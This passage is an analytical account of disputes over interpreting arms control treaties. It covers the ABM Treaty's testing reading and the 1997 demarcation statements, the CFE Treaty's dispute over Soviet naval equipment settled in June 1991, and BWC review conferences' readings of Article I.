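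The question did not stay moot for long, because the narrow reading restricted tests. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained at a White House meeting that engineers had designed an experiment called Delta 181 to intercept its target and then had to redesign it "to miss". In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Weinberger agreed that the administration had to consult Congress and its allies about the new interpretation, but saw no need for "haggling with the Soviets". Yet the Soviet Union was the only other party to the treaty, and without its agreement the new reading could not be a subsequent agreement under the law of treaties, however well the text supported it.

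The parties' conduct also gave Weinberger little support. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reports that Washington and Moscow had both followed the narrow interpretation for fifteen years. This is evidence of a shared understanding, but it is weaker than it sounds because for much of that time neither side had a space weapon ready to test.

The effective resistance came from the Senate. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) described how senators spent months getting the secret negotiating record from the administration, which had wanted them to accept the new interpretation without seeing it. In March 1987 Senator Sam Nunn published a detailed attack on the legal opinion by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. Sofaer then conceded shortcomings in the part about the Senate's 1972 proceedings, but in May he produced a new study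 that still supported testing.

Nunn argued, mainly on constitutional grounds, that the treaty "means what the Senate of the United States was told it meant" and that a president could not change that meaning alone. In September 1987 the Senate voted to limit SDI testing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of ‘Star Wars’ System* reported. When Reagan submitted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles the following year, senators demanded its whole negotiating record too. A senator writing in the New York Review of Books doubted that such records helped in interpreting treaties, because Nunn and Sofaer had both relied on the ABM record and it had "resolved nothing".

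The dispute arose partly because Statement D did not define "other physical principles". Even supporters of the broad interpretation had to argue about what the phrase covered. Holmes and Weinrod included rockets that destroy a warhead by hitting it, because these used infrared sensors instead of radar and carried no nuclear charge. Critics replied that the basic technology had existed in 1972. The SCC could have worked on that boundary, since Statement D assigned it the discussion of limits on new systems. But the American government sought a new reading only when it had a program that needed one, and its defense secretary preferred not to ask the Soviet Union. Congress restrained the government through its control over the budget, a safeguard the Soviet system lacked.

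### Drawing a line by speed and range

The third dispute suited the commission better. The treaty limited defenses against "strategic" ballistic missiles but gave no speed or range at which a missile became strategic. In the 1990s the United States was developing defenses against theater missiles, which have shorter ranges and threaten troops or nearby countries. Article VI(a) allowed such defenses only if they had no capability against strategic missiles and the parties did not test them in an ABM mode. As theater defenses became faster, it was harder to be sure that they had no capability against strategic missiles.

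Negotiations on this line took nearly four years. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined Russia and the United States in the SCC's work in 1993, because the five governments had to decide who had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations. The delegates could not settle everything themselves, so Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin reached the understandings on faster interceptors at Helsinki in March 1997. The SCC turned these into treaty language by August, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997). On September 26, the five states signed two agreed statements in New York, which are both included in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*.

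| | First Agreed Statement | Second Agreed Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | At most 3 km per second | Above 3 km per second |
| Target missile in tests | At most 5 km per second and 3,500 km range | At most 5 km per second and 3,500 km range |
| Legal effect | The parties accept that the system complies with Article VI(a) | The parties must respect the target limits, but each judges whether its own system otherwise complies |
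| Space-based interceptors | Outside the statement, which treats them all as faster than 3 km per second | Banned, along with substitutes such as space-based lasers |

The two target limits describe nearly the same missile, because a missile that has to travel farther must be going faster when its engines stop. In a simple model without air or rotation, the lowest speed v that carries a warhead a distance d around the Earth is given by v² = (GM/R) × 2s/(1 + s), where s is the sine of d/2R, R is the Earth's radius, and GM/R is about 62.6 km² per second². This gives about 5.2 km per second for 3,500 km and about 7.2 for an intercontinental range of 10,000 km. Real missiles need slightly less speed, because they are already some distance up and along their path when the engines stop. An intercontinental warhead therefore arrives with roughly twice the energy per kilogram of a 3,500 km one, and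 tests against only the slower target do not show that a defense can stop it.

The interceptor's speed matters for a different reason, which is that a faster interceptor can protect a larger area. Ignoring the time needed to accelerate, an interceptor at 3 km per second covers 300 km in 100 seconds, while one at 5.5 km per second covers 550 km and could reach targets over more than three times the area. A few batteries of the faster kind might protect a large part of a country. Another government can also measure speeds and ranges by watching a test, whereas it has to guess capability.

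The choice of 3 km per second was probably also convenient. The State Department's fact sheets, in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997), list three American programs below that speed: the Patriot PAC-3, the Navy Area defense and the Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD). The United States had already certified all three as compliant.

THAAD shows how the rules would have worked. If its interceptor never exceeded 3 km per second and the Army tested it against a target with a range of 3,000 km and a top speed of 4.8 km per second, the First Agreed Statement would leave Russia no grounds to complain about the system under Article VI(a). If the Army then used a target that reached 5.3 km per second, THAAD would lose this protection. That would not automatically be a violation, but the parties would again have to argue about capability and the 1978 criteria,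 which the new statements left unchanged. If instead the interceptor itself reached 3.2 km per second, the Second Agreed Statement would apply, and the United States would judge for itself whether the system complied with the rest of Article VI(a).

So the numerical limits settled only the easier cases, and each government decided the difficult ones for itself. The Navy Theater-Wide system was likely to exceed 3 km per second, and the United States had certified that system too. Each party also declared that it had no plans for land-based or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 km per second, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5, but it could change those plans. The First Agreed Statement did not restrict help from satellites either. A slow interceptor could use tracking data from space to launch earlier, which would enlarge the area it protected without changing any of the measured speeds.

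### Ratification and withdrawal

The 1978 statement had applied from the day the commissioners initialed it. The 1997 statements were to take effect only with a memorandum that made the four former Soviet republics parties to the treaty, and all five governments first had to ratify or approve that memorandum. One reluctant legislature could therefore delay the interpretation of a phrase in Article VI.

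In November 1996 the Clinton administration told Congress that it intended to sign and carry out the agreements without the Senate's consent. In *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run*, Spring (1997) objected that the agreements effectively altered the treaty. Spring wrote for the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the ABM Treaty, but the objection had some merit. Although the First Agreed Statement reads like an interpretation, the memorandum replaced one party to the treaty with four. The Second Agreed Statement also banned space-based defenses against theater missiles, though the treaty did not limit theater missile defenses. By the time the agreements were signed, the State Department accepted that they needed ratification or approval. Clinton never submitted them to the Senate, so they never took effect.

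This time the commission had found measurable criteria for an unclear term, and five governments had signed them. But the will to be bound by them was lacking, chiefly in Washington, where many senators did not want to strengthen a treaty they hoped to end.

Meanwhile, the United States now wanted to defend its whole territory against a small number of long-range missiles, which no interpretation could allow because Article I of the treaty forbade a territorial defense outright. The Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* lists proposals from 2000 for a protocol on national missile defense, but the two governments did not agree on one. Article XV allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were at stake. The United States left in June 2002, which ended the treaty, and has since operated interceptors in Alaska and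 California against long-range missiles, according to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

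## Soviet tanks reassigned to naval units under the CFE Treaty, 1990–1991

The ABM Treaty had only two parties, but the CFE Treaty on conventional forces in Europe had 22, and its first serious dispute set the Soviet Union against the other 21. The dispute began on November 19, 1990, the day the parties signed the treaty and exchanged figures on their equipment. The Soviet Union left thousands of tanks, armored vehicles and guns out of its count because they belonged to the navy or to other organizations outside the army.

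The governments settled the matter in less than seven months, before the treaty entered into force, but they never agreed on what the disputed article meant.

### The counting rule

The treaty limited heavy equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact each 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles and 20,000 artillery pieces, and also capped combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Soviet Union's share of the Warsaw Pact's tank limit was 13,150.

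The definition of a tank was not in dispute. According to *Inspections and Verification*, part of a Senate report on the treaty, NATO first wanted to count tanks weighing at least 26 metric tons, while the Warsaw Pact wanted a minimum of 16. In June 1990 they agreed on a minimum weight of 16.5 metric tons and a gun of at least 75 millimeters.

Article III determined which of these tanks counted toward the treaty's limits. As printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), it covered "all" equipment in the area that met the definitions, with seven exceptions. A party could leave out equipment that was being manufactured, used only for research, kept in historical collections, awaiting disposal, awaiting export, or crossing the area for no more than seven days. It could also leave out armored combat vehicles and some helicopters held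 by organizations built for peacetime internal security, but not their tanks or artillery.

The CFE Treaty makes no exception for navies, but the Soviet Union claimed that Article III did not cover equipment held by its naval infantry (marines), coastal defense forces, Strategic Rocket Forces and civil defense units. The naval units had only recently received much of their equipment. At a July 1991 hearing, published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as *The CFE Treaty* (1991), Senator Richard Lugar described the coastal defense units as "newly created".

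The Soviet position had some basis in the negotiations. The negotiating mandate had excluded naval forces, and the negotiators had agreed that naval infantry units would not be subject to routine inspection. A separate declaration let each alliance keep 430 land-based naval aircraft outside the treaty's limits. NATO wanted that cap to stop Moscow from moving air force planes into the navy, but the negotiators had not taken the same precaution with tanks.

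Still, the treaty's text favors counting the naval units' tanks. It defines a tank by its weight, armor and gun, regardless of who owns it. When the drafters wanted to exempt an organization's equipment, as they did with internal security forces, they wrote an exception. The aircraft declaration suggests that they also set naval equipment aside when they meant to. The rule on inspections affected how easily others could check a naval unit's tanks, not whether those tanks counted.

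### Reconciling the totals

Published accounts give several totals for the missing equipment, mostly because they count different organizations at different dates. A US government commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, says the Soviet figures at signature left out "over 6,000 items". A later history, *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, gives the number as 6,289.

The signatories had 90 days to correct their data. In February 1991 the Soviet Union conceded that it should have counted the equipment of DOSAAF, a society that gave civilians military training, and the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces. That left almost 5,500 items in dispute. If 6,289 is the correct figure for the items originally in dispute, the correction covered about 800 of them.

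The Soviet government later specified most of the remainder:

| Holder | Tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defense | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Sum | 933 | 3,426 | 1,080 | 5,439 |

Civil defense presumably held the few dozen items that make up the difference between 5,439 and "almost 5,500." Some American sources give smaller totals of 3,000 to 4,000, which cover only the naval and coastal units. Those units held 3,738.

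The 933 tanks were only about 7 percent of the Soviet allowance, and NATO could have accepted them. The greater danger was that the Soviet interpretation set no limit on how many tanks could be exempt. If a tank stopped counting when its division began reporting to the navy, the general staff could exempt as many divisions as it liked without moving any vehicles.

### Bargaining between capitals

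The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's former allies, rejected the claim, saying it had no foundation in the text or the negotiating record. The point about the negotiating record was harder to prove because, as Lugar told the Senate, no complete record existed. With more than twenty delegations involved, much of the bargaining had taken place without the Americans.

The other signatories' main leverage over the Soviet Union was ratification, which they delayed. President George H. W. Bush withheld the treaty from the Senate. He also reportedly told Mikhail Gorbachev that the dispute would prevent a summit planned for June in Moscow (Lowenthal, 1992, *The CFE Treaty*, Congressional Research Service).

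Lowenthal's account of the offers that followed relies largely on press reports. In January 1991 the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, proposed exempting three divisions and promised to ask for no more exemptions. Secretary of State James Baker refused. By the start of April, Moscow was offering to move two coastal defense divisions' weapons east of the Urals to replace older equipment there, which it would then destroy. The other naval units would stay where they were and would not be counted under the treaty.

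Bush wrote back accepting the withdrawal, but asked the Soviets to remove additional weapons equal in number to those of the naval infantry. He also dropped the demand that Moscow affirm the other signatories' interpretation. From then on the two governments bargained over quantities of equipment, which was much easier for them than agreeing on what Article III meant.

Some senators disliked this approach. On April 22 Claiborne Pell, Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden urged Bush to submit the treaty at once, with a Senate condition requiring strict adherence to Article III. They thought this would help Gorbachev control his generals. Lowenthal points out that it would also have undercut any compromise that accepted less than strict adherence from Moscow.

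Soviet generals seemed to be the main obstacle. Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the general staff, to Washington in May. Moiseyev agreed to bring the naval equipment under the treaty's limits, but wanted them changed so that the Soviet army could keep more equipment in active units, including about 750 armored vehicles. The United States refused. Baker and Bessmertnykh reached a deal in Lisbon on June 1.

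### The settlement of June 14, 1991

Any party could call an extraordinary conference, and France asked for one. It met in Vienna on June 14. The Soviet government read out a statement in seven sections, and the other 21 governments accepted it in matching statements.

The Soviet statement first capped the equipment of the naval infantry, coastal defense and rocket forces at the numbers they held on the day of signature. It then required the Soviet Union to keep its other forces below its treaty limits by as many items as the naval and coastal units held, which had the same numerical effect as counting those items toward the limits from the start. Under the limit of 13,150 tanks, the 933 in those units left 12,217 for the rest of the Soviet forces in the area. If the naval units went down to 500 tanks, the others could go up to 12,650.

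The Soviet Union also had to make reductions equal to what the naval and coastal units had held at signature, on top of those it already owed:

- It would destroy 933 tanks or convert them to civilian use.
- It would destroy 1,080 artillery pieces, since the treaty had no procedure for converting artillery.
- It would destroy or convert 972 armored vehicles, and modify another 753 so that they no longer counted.

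The 753 vehicles were MT-LBs, which are light armored carriers. Under a rule already in the treaty, an MT-LB became a "look-alike", which the treaty did not limit, once workers had removed the seats along one side and welded in ammunition racks so that it could no longer carry an infantry squad. Moiseyev had wanted to keep 750 vehicles, close to the same number, and the negotiators may have met part of his request this way.

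The Soviets had to make half of these reductions inside the treaty area. For the other half, they could move the equipment beyond the Urals and destroy an equal number of items there. American lawyers noticed that half of 933 tanks was 466.5. The Soviet negotiators said it was "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

The Strategic Rocket Forces' 1,701 armored personnel carriers, by contrast, stayed outside the limits under the exception for internal security, on condition that these forces acquired no more of them and nothing heavier. This was a generous use of the exception, because the forces' job was to launch nuclear missiles. Moscow argued that the vehicles protected the missiles from unrest at home, and Lugar thought the concession tolerable because personnel carriers were not the equipment that most threatened Europe. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that the treaty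 placed no such restrictions on other internal security organizations.

Section VI of the statement dealt with future cases. All land-based equipment in the area that fell into the limited categories would count, "irrespective of assignment", unless the statement, the treaty or the naval aircraft declaration specified otherwise. None of the three made an exception for civil defense, so its equipment counted. More importantly, the Soviet Union could no longer exempt a division by transferring it to another service. The American commentary calls Section VI "in many ways the most important provision", which seems right, since the other sections dealt with existing equipment.

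Some equipment could still be kept outside the treaty's limits, because Section VI preserved the treaty's exceptions. In 1995, Lunev alleged in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* that Moscow had since built up more than two dozen Interior Ministry divisions with thousands of exempt tanks and other weapons. Lunev was a former Soviet military intelligence officer, and his claim needs some caution. The exception never covered tanks or artillery, as the Soviet Union conceded in February 1991, so Interior Ministry units could legally have kept only armored vehicles and some helicopters outside the limits.

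### Binding, but outside the treaty

The United States had concluded that no solution would work if it forced either side to formally abandon its reading of Article III. The drafters therefore chose words that both sides could sign. Describing the naval tanks as equipment "limited by the Treaty", the treaty's own term, would have conceded the Western argument. The statement refers instead to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which identifies the type of equipment without settling whether Article III limits it. The Soviet Union also promised "separate" information on the naval units, in keeping with its view that they were not part of its conventional armed forces.

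Biden told the July hearing that the Soviets had agreed "to act as if" the treaty covered the equipment. Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the Soviet Union would "in practice comply with the limits" (Hansard, 1991). Lugar said the deal made the Soviets comply without making them admit a violation.

The Soviet government described its promises as obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty". The same phrase had appeared in the declaration on naval aircraft, but there it described political commitments, which have no legal force. This time, the government specified that its statement was legally binding, would enter into force with the treaty and would last as long as the treaty did. The 21 replies were also binding, so the 22 statements together formed a separate international agreement.

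Suppose the Soviet Union had later kept 12,500 tanks in its army and 933 in its naval units, a total of 13,433. On the Western reading, it would have broken both the treaty and the statement. On the Soviet reading, the treaty covered only the 12,500, so it would have broken only the statement. Either way, it would have broken a binding promise and had to get rid of 283 tanks.

A breach of the statement did not automatically breach the treaty, although it might have given another party grounds to withdraw. Biden worried about this and wanted a Senate condition that would make the agreement equivalent to part of the treaty. Lugar asked whether binding side agreements were part of US law at all. The Senate approved the treaty in November 1991 by 90 to 4, with conditions.

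The settlement on naval equipment was a practical arrangement, not an agreed interpretation of Article III. The Soviet Union accepted the Western rule as a new obligation without conceding that the rule had already bound it. In a report dated December 24, 1991, months after the United States accepted the settlement, President Bush still called the Soviet underreporting a violation.

### What the Joint Consultative Group did

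The Joint Consultative Group (JCG), the treaty's standing body, played a smaller part in this than its mandate suggests. The treaty did not enter into force until November 1992. Until then, the signatories had agreed to apply only certain provisions, including those on the JCG itself, the exchange of data and the right to call an extraordinary conference. They left out Article III and the paragraph under which the JCG was to resolve "ambiguities and differences of interpretation". The JCG could therefore discuss whether the Soviet data were accurate, but it did not yet have formal power to settle what Article III meant, and even with that power it could not have overruled the Soviet delegate.

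The JCG made some progress on the data. James Woolsey, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets had failed to declare about 1,000 aircraft. After discussions in the JCG, they added between 100 and 200 to their figures, leaving some 800 in dispute.

Moscow also made a separate pledge to the JCG on the day of the settlement. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union had moved 57,300 tanks, armored vehicles and artillery pieces beyond the Urals, out of the treaty's reach. This was legal, but it alarmed the other signatories. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces there by the end of 1995. It used the verb "will", where the binding statement used "shall", to mark the pledge as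 a political commitment. Lugar's claim that the Soviets would have to destroy twice as much as they had expected depends on including these 14,500 items. The binding statement added only 3,738 items to the roughly 19,000 that the treaty already required the Soviets to eliminate.

In effect, the two governments negotiated the settlement and the extraordinary conference made it binding on all the parties. The JCG became more useful once the parties agreed on what they wanted. When Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence in 1991, the treaty's area still included them as Soviet territory. On October 18, the JCG's chairman recorded an agreement that the area no longer included the three countries, but that Soviet equipment there would still count against Soviet limits. The agreement was legally binding, and the parties added that it would not set a precedent.

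After the Soviet Union broke up, the JCG worked out understandings that adapted the treaty to the successor states. An extraordinary conference in Oslo confirmed them in June 1992. One provided that the treaty's opening paragraph "shall be understood to read" with a new list of 29 countries, including Russia, Ukraine and Georgia. The conference also declared that its document "in no way alters" the parties' rights and obligations. Changing the list of parties this way stretches the idea of interpretation a long way, but nobody objected, and the parties avoided having to negotiate a new treaty.

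### Late destruction and the end of the treaty

Russia inherited most of the Soviet pledges and was slow to carry out the one on equipment beyond the Urals. It destroyed little there in 1992 and 1993 and only slightly more afterward. Six weeks before the deadline at the end of 1995, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the JCG that Russia could not afford to finish in time and that the weather had already ruined the equipment. He asked for three more years. The JCG discussed the request but did not reach agreement. In May 1996 the treaty's first review conference accepted a new declaration in which Russia moved the deadline to 2000 and promised to display the weathered vehicles with their hatches open so that others could see their condition.

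In late 1995, a Russian coastal defense division and a marine brigade were still in Crimea because Russia and Ukraine had not decided how to divide the Black Sea Fleet. Lunev reported that the units' equipment put Ukraine technically over its limits. By then, the argument was about which country's limits the naval equipment counted against, rather than whether it counted at all.

By then Russia was more concerned about the treaty's limits on its northern and southern flanks, which restricted what it could deploy in the Caucasus during the war in Chechnya. The parties signed a revised treaty in 1999 that raised those limits, but the NATO countries did not ratify it because Russia had not withdrawn its troops from Georgia and Moldova as promised. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 but kept attending the JCG until March 2015. *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced in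 Moscow* (Felgenhauer, 2015) reports that Russia's representative complained that month that Western governments used the meetings for "ritualistic and pointless pleas" to comply. Russia asked Belarus to represent it on the JCG after that, and formally withdrew from the treaty in 2023.

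## Biological Weapons Convention review conferences and the scope of Article I

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) defines biological weapons mainly by purpose, because the bacteria in a weapon may be identical to those in a hospital laboratory. The CFE Treaty, by contrast, defined a tank by its weight, armor and gun, so an inspector could usually recognize one by looking at it. Defining biological weapons by purpose has let the parties apply the definition to new science without amending it, but has also made breaches hard to prove.

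### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I forbids parties ever to make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents, such as bacteria and viruses, unless the type and quantity can be justified by a peaceful purpose. Such purposes include preventing disease and "protective" work, such as testing masks. The ban applies equally to toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production". It also extends to weapons and delivery equipment built to spread these materials in war or for other "hostile purposes". The convention does not list banned diseases or define "agent" or "toxin".

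The test for agents and toxins is called the general purpose criterion. It bans a material unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

A vaccine laboratory may keep a few vials of a dangerous strain of the anthrax bacterium to check that vaccinated animals survive infection, and it may grow a weakened strain by the hundred liters to make the vaccine. Both activities have a peaceful justification. If the laboratory grew the dangerous strain by the hundred liters and milled it into a powder fine enough to reach the lungs, it would have far more than any vaccine test needs and would break Article I, even if nobody had built a bomb to hold the powder.

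The few vials would also be illegal if the government kept them as seed stock for a weapon, although a visitor would see the same freezer with the same labels.

### What the conferences added

The parties interpret the convention at review conferences by adopting additional understandings. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, quotes the official definition, under which an additional understanding either "interprets, defines or elaborates the meaning or scope" of a provision or gives guidance on how to implement it. The parties adopt these understandings by consensus and record them in the article-by-article section of the final declaration. The convention has fifteen articles, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Additional understandings and agreements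 reached by previous Review Conferences* (2011) lists the understandings over 22 pages.

The main readings of Article I come from the conferences' declarations, several of which the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Background information document* (2018) summarizes:

| Conference | Reading of Article I |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Broad enough to cover recent scientific developments |
| 1986 | Covers all relevant current and future scientific developments; covers natural and artificially created agents and toxins, including synthetic versions of toxins |
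| 1991 | Covers agents that affect animals and plants as well as humans |
| 1996 | Effectively prohibits the use of biological weapons |
| 2001–2002 | No agreed text |
| 2006 | Restates the earlier readings together and adds the components of agents and toxins |
| 2011 and 2016 | Reaffirms the earlier readings |
| 2022 | No agreed text |

Most of these understandings confirm what the text already implied. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin from castor beans. A chemist may be able to make a toxin without the organism, or a close variant that no organism produces, and a government might then argue that the result was merely a chemical. The words "whatever their origin or method of production" already counted against that argument. After 1986, a government making it would also have had to explain why it had joined a consensus that synthetic versions were covered.

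In August 2026 the Brazilian chair of a BWC working group told delegates about recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The 1986 reading already covers such viruses because they are artificially created agents, so the parties do not need a new understanding. A state that makes one without a peaceful justification breaks Article I. It is less clear whether a state that only has the design on a computer has "developed" an agent.

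A helpful understanding can still be narrower than the text it explains. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the convention must also address threats to agriculture and to materiel (military equipment and supplies). A microbe bred to spoil fuel might harm no human, animal or plant, so the 1991 reading would not help much. But Article I does not specify a victim, so it should cover this microbe too.

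The understandings themselves can also need interpreting. In 2011 and 2016 the conferences encouraged parties to report "biannually" on their peaceful cooperation, a word that in English can mean twice a year or every two years. Delegates noticed the ambiguity in August 2026, when they wanted to reuse the wording. They compared the text in the six official languages and found that the five non-English versions meant every two years, which was also how often governments had been reporting.

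These texts meet the International Law Commission's test for a subsequent agreement fairly well, which is whether the parties agreed in substance. They are specific, and the parties repeated them at several conferences. They were also easy to accept, because no government was openly defending a right to make synthetic toxins for war.

### Whether the convention bans use

Article I does not include the word "use". The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons in war, but many governments had joined it with a reservation that let them retaliate with them if an enemy used them first.

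At the fourth review conference, in 1996, Iran proposed an amendment to name use explicitly in Article I and in the convention's title. This would have given the states that accepted it the clearest possible rule, but under Article XI, an amendment takes effect only once a majority of parties have accepted it, and then only for those that have. For years, the convention might have named use for some parties but not for others. A government that had not accepted the amendment could have argued that the original text did not ban use, since otherwise the amendment would have been unnecessary.

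The conference instead reaffirmed that the convention effectively prohibits use under all circumstances. This follows from Article I because a government must possess anthrax before it can spread it, and once it intends to spread it, it no longer has a peaceful justification for keeping the bacteria. Keeping them then breaches Article I, even if a vaccine laboratory acquired them lawfully. Article I also bars a government from keeping biological weapons for retaliation, even if it has reserved the right to retaliate with them.

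The wording was more explicit by 2011, when a paper of the BWC Seventh Review Conference has the conference reaffirm that use "in any way and under any circumstances" that is inconsistent with peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I". The word "effectively" indicates that the ban on use follows from the ban on possession. Calling this a reaffirmation was tactful, because no government had to admit that it had ever read the convention differently.

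The parties never adopted Iran's amendment, but later conferences kept the 1996 reading. For this question, an understanding was probably better than an amendment because it applied to all the parties at once instead of leaving some with the old text.

### The dispute over definitions and lists

The convention has never had inspectors. In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts to look for ways to check compliance. The experts identified 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to medical examinations. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft a legally binding instrument. The first item in its mandate was "definitions of terms and objective criteria".

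This started an argument about whether anyone should define the terms of Article I. Some delegations wanted the new protocol to define "toxin", "hostile purposes" and other terms. The draft also had provisional headings for lists of agents and for thresholds. A footnote in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) records the two positions without naming the delegations that held them. Some argued that any definition of Article I terms would amend the convention outside the procedure in Article XI, which the group had no mandate to do. Others argued that definitions were "indispensable for the purposes of a verification mechanism" and would not amend the convention.

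The case for definitions was practical. An inspector can measure a fermenter's volume and take a sample, but cannot observe its owner's purpose. Companies also needed to know in advance which activities to declare.

The draft shows why other delegations were worried. One proposal defined "hostile purposes" as the use of biological weapons "by a State", so a government that made weapons for a terrorist group could have argued that its purpose was not hostile. Another proposal defined a biological weapon as one "specifically designed to cause disease", death or other harm, which applies more clearly to a bomb than to a tank of bacteria. Thresholds have a different weakness, because a laboratory that stays below a limit of a few grams can grow far more bacteria within days.

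The draft offered a reasonable compromise, using its list of agents to determine what had to be declared. If the list included anthrax but not a newly engineered virus, a laboratory would have to report work with anthrax but not with the virus. Making the virus for a weapon would still violate Article I. The remaining danger was that governments would gradually come to treat the list as the full extent of the ban.

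The legal objection was weaker than it sounded, because the law of treaties presumes that parties who agree on a meaning are interpreting the treaty, not amending it. But a protocol binds only the states that join it, so if half the parties had joined, the terms in Article I would have remained undefined for the other half.

The group never resolved the matter. In the 1999 draft, even the heading "Definitions" was in square brackets, which diplomats use for text that is not agreed. In April 2001 the chair proposed compromises on all the outstanding issues. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the group could not agree on a report of its work. Its mandate still formally exists, because the parties specified in 2022 that a new working group would not replace it.

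### Breadth and proof

In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk led the United States and others to suspect a military accident. The first review conference met in March 1980. According to Revill and colleagues, the parties set the matter aside until they had adopted their final declaration. They agreed that Article I was comprehensive while the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries (the governments that hold the official copies), was secretly breaking it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive biological weapons program.

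The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, so the dispute was about facts rather than the meaning of Article I. In the ABM Treaty disputes, by contrast, everyone could see the radar near Krasnoyarsk, so Moscow had to argue about what kind of radar it was.

Similarly, in 1986 the United States accused the Soviet Union of producing toxins and using them in Laos, Kampuchea (Cambodia) and Afghanistan. The Soviet delegation denied it, but both countries joined the consensus that Article I covered all future scientific developments. Many scientists later concluded that the "yellow rain" in the American accusation was bee droppings, so accusers can also have trouble with proof. In 1996 the conference left Iraq's admitted violations out of its final document, which made it easier to agree on continuing the protocol negotiations.

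A broad definition leaves a government without legal excuses, but the government can still deny the facts. To prove a breach of the general purpose criterion, an accuser usually needs evidence of intent, such as documents, testimony from defectors, delivery equipment or unexplained quantities of an agent. The word "protective" makes this harder, because a state may lawfully grow some of a dangerous agent to test masks, detectors and vaccines, and an early weapons program could look much the same.

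The convention's complaints procedure has not made up for the lack of inspectors. The parties agreed in 1980 that any of them may request a consultative meeting. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and the meeting ended without an agreed conclusion.

A fixed limit, such as a maximum volume of virulent anthrax, would be easier to enforce, but governments would then know which agents and quantities they could keep without explanation. For a ban on a whole class of weapons, the broad definition seems better, because a gap in the ban could make an entire weapons program legal. But enforcing the broad definition requires inspections or good intelligence, and the convention provides neither.

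### Missing texts and neglected science

The conference that began in November 2001 could not adopt a final report, partly because the collapse of the protocol negotiations had left the parties divided. They adjourned until November 2002, when they still could not agree on an article-by-article text and settled for a program of annual meetings. The 2022 conference also adopted decisions about future work without an article-by-article text. Earlier understandings remain in place when a conference fails to agree on a new text, but the most recent agreed reading of Article I is now ten years old.

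Article XII requires reviews to "take into account any new scientific and technological developments" relevant to the convention. Nicholas Sims, who has written several histories of the convention, concluded in 2011 that the conferences had "never successfully reviewed" such developments. Revill and colleagues, who had attended many of these meetings, judged that the 2011 and 2016 conferences had also lacked a significant review.

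The parties declared in 1986 that Article I covered all future science, but then mostly did not examine that science together. The declaration may have made doing so seem less urgent. But a government can know that Article I applies to gene editing without knowing which gene editing experiments have a protective justification. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) notes that many parties now consider a brief review every five years insufficient.

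### The Working Group and its science mechanism

In December 2022 the parties created a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, including its compliance and verification. The parties also asked it to propose a permanent mechanism for reviewing scientific developments. The group works by consensus.

By late 2024, many governments wanted to hold a special conference in 2025 to establish this mechanism and another for international cooperation. Near the end of the December session, Russia interpreted the Working Group's mandate as ruling this out. Thirty-nine countries submitted a paper with the opposite interpretation, but they could not go ahead without Russia's agreement.

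The December 2025 session closed without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft by the end of August 2026, but all of that agreement is provisional until the whole report passes. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

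The last scheduled session opened on December 7, 2026, and was due to end on December 11. In a video message on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

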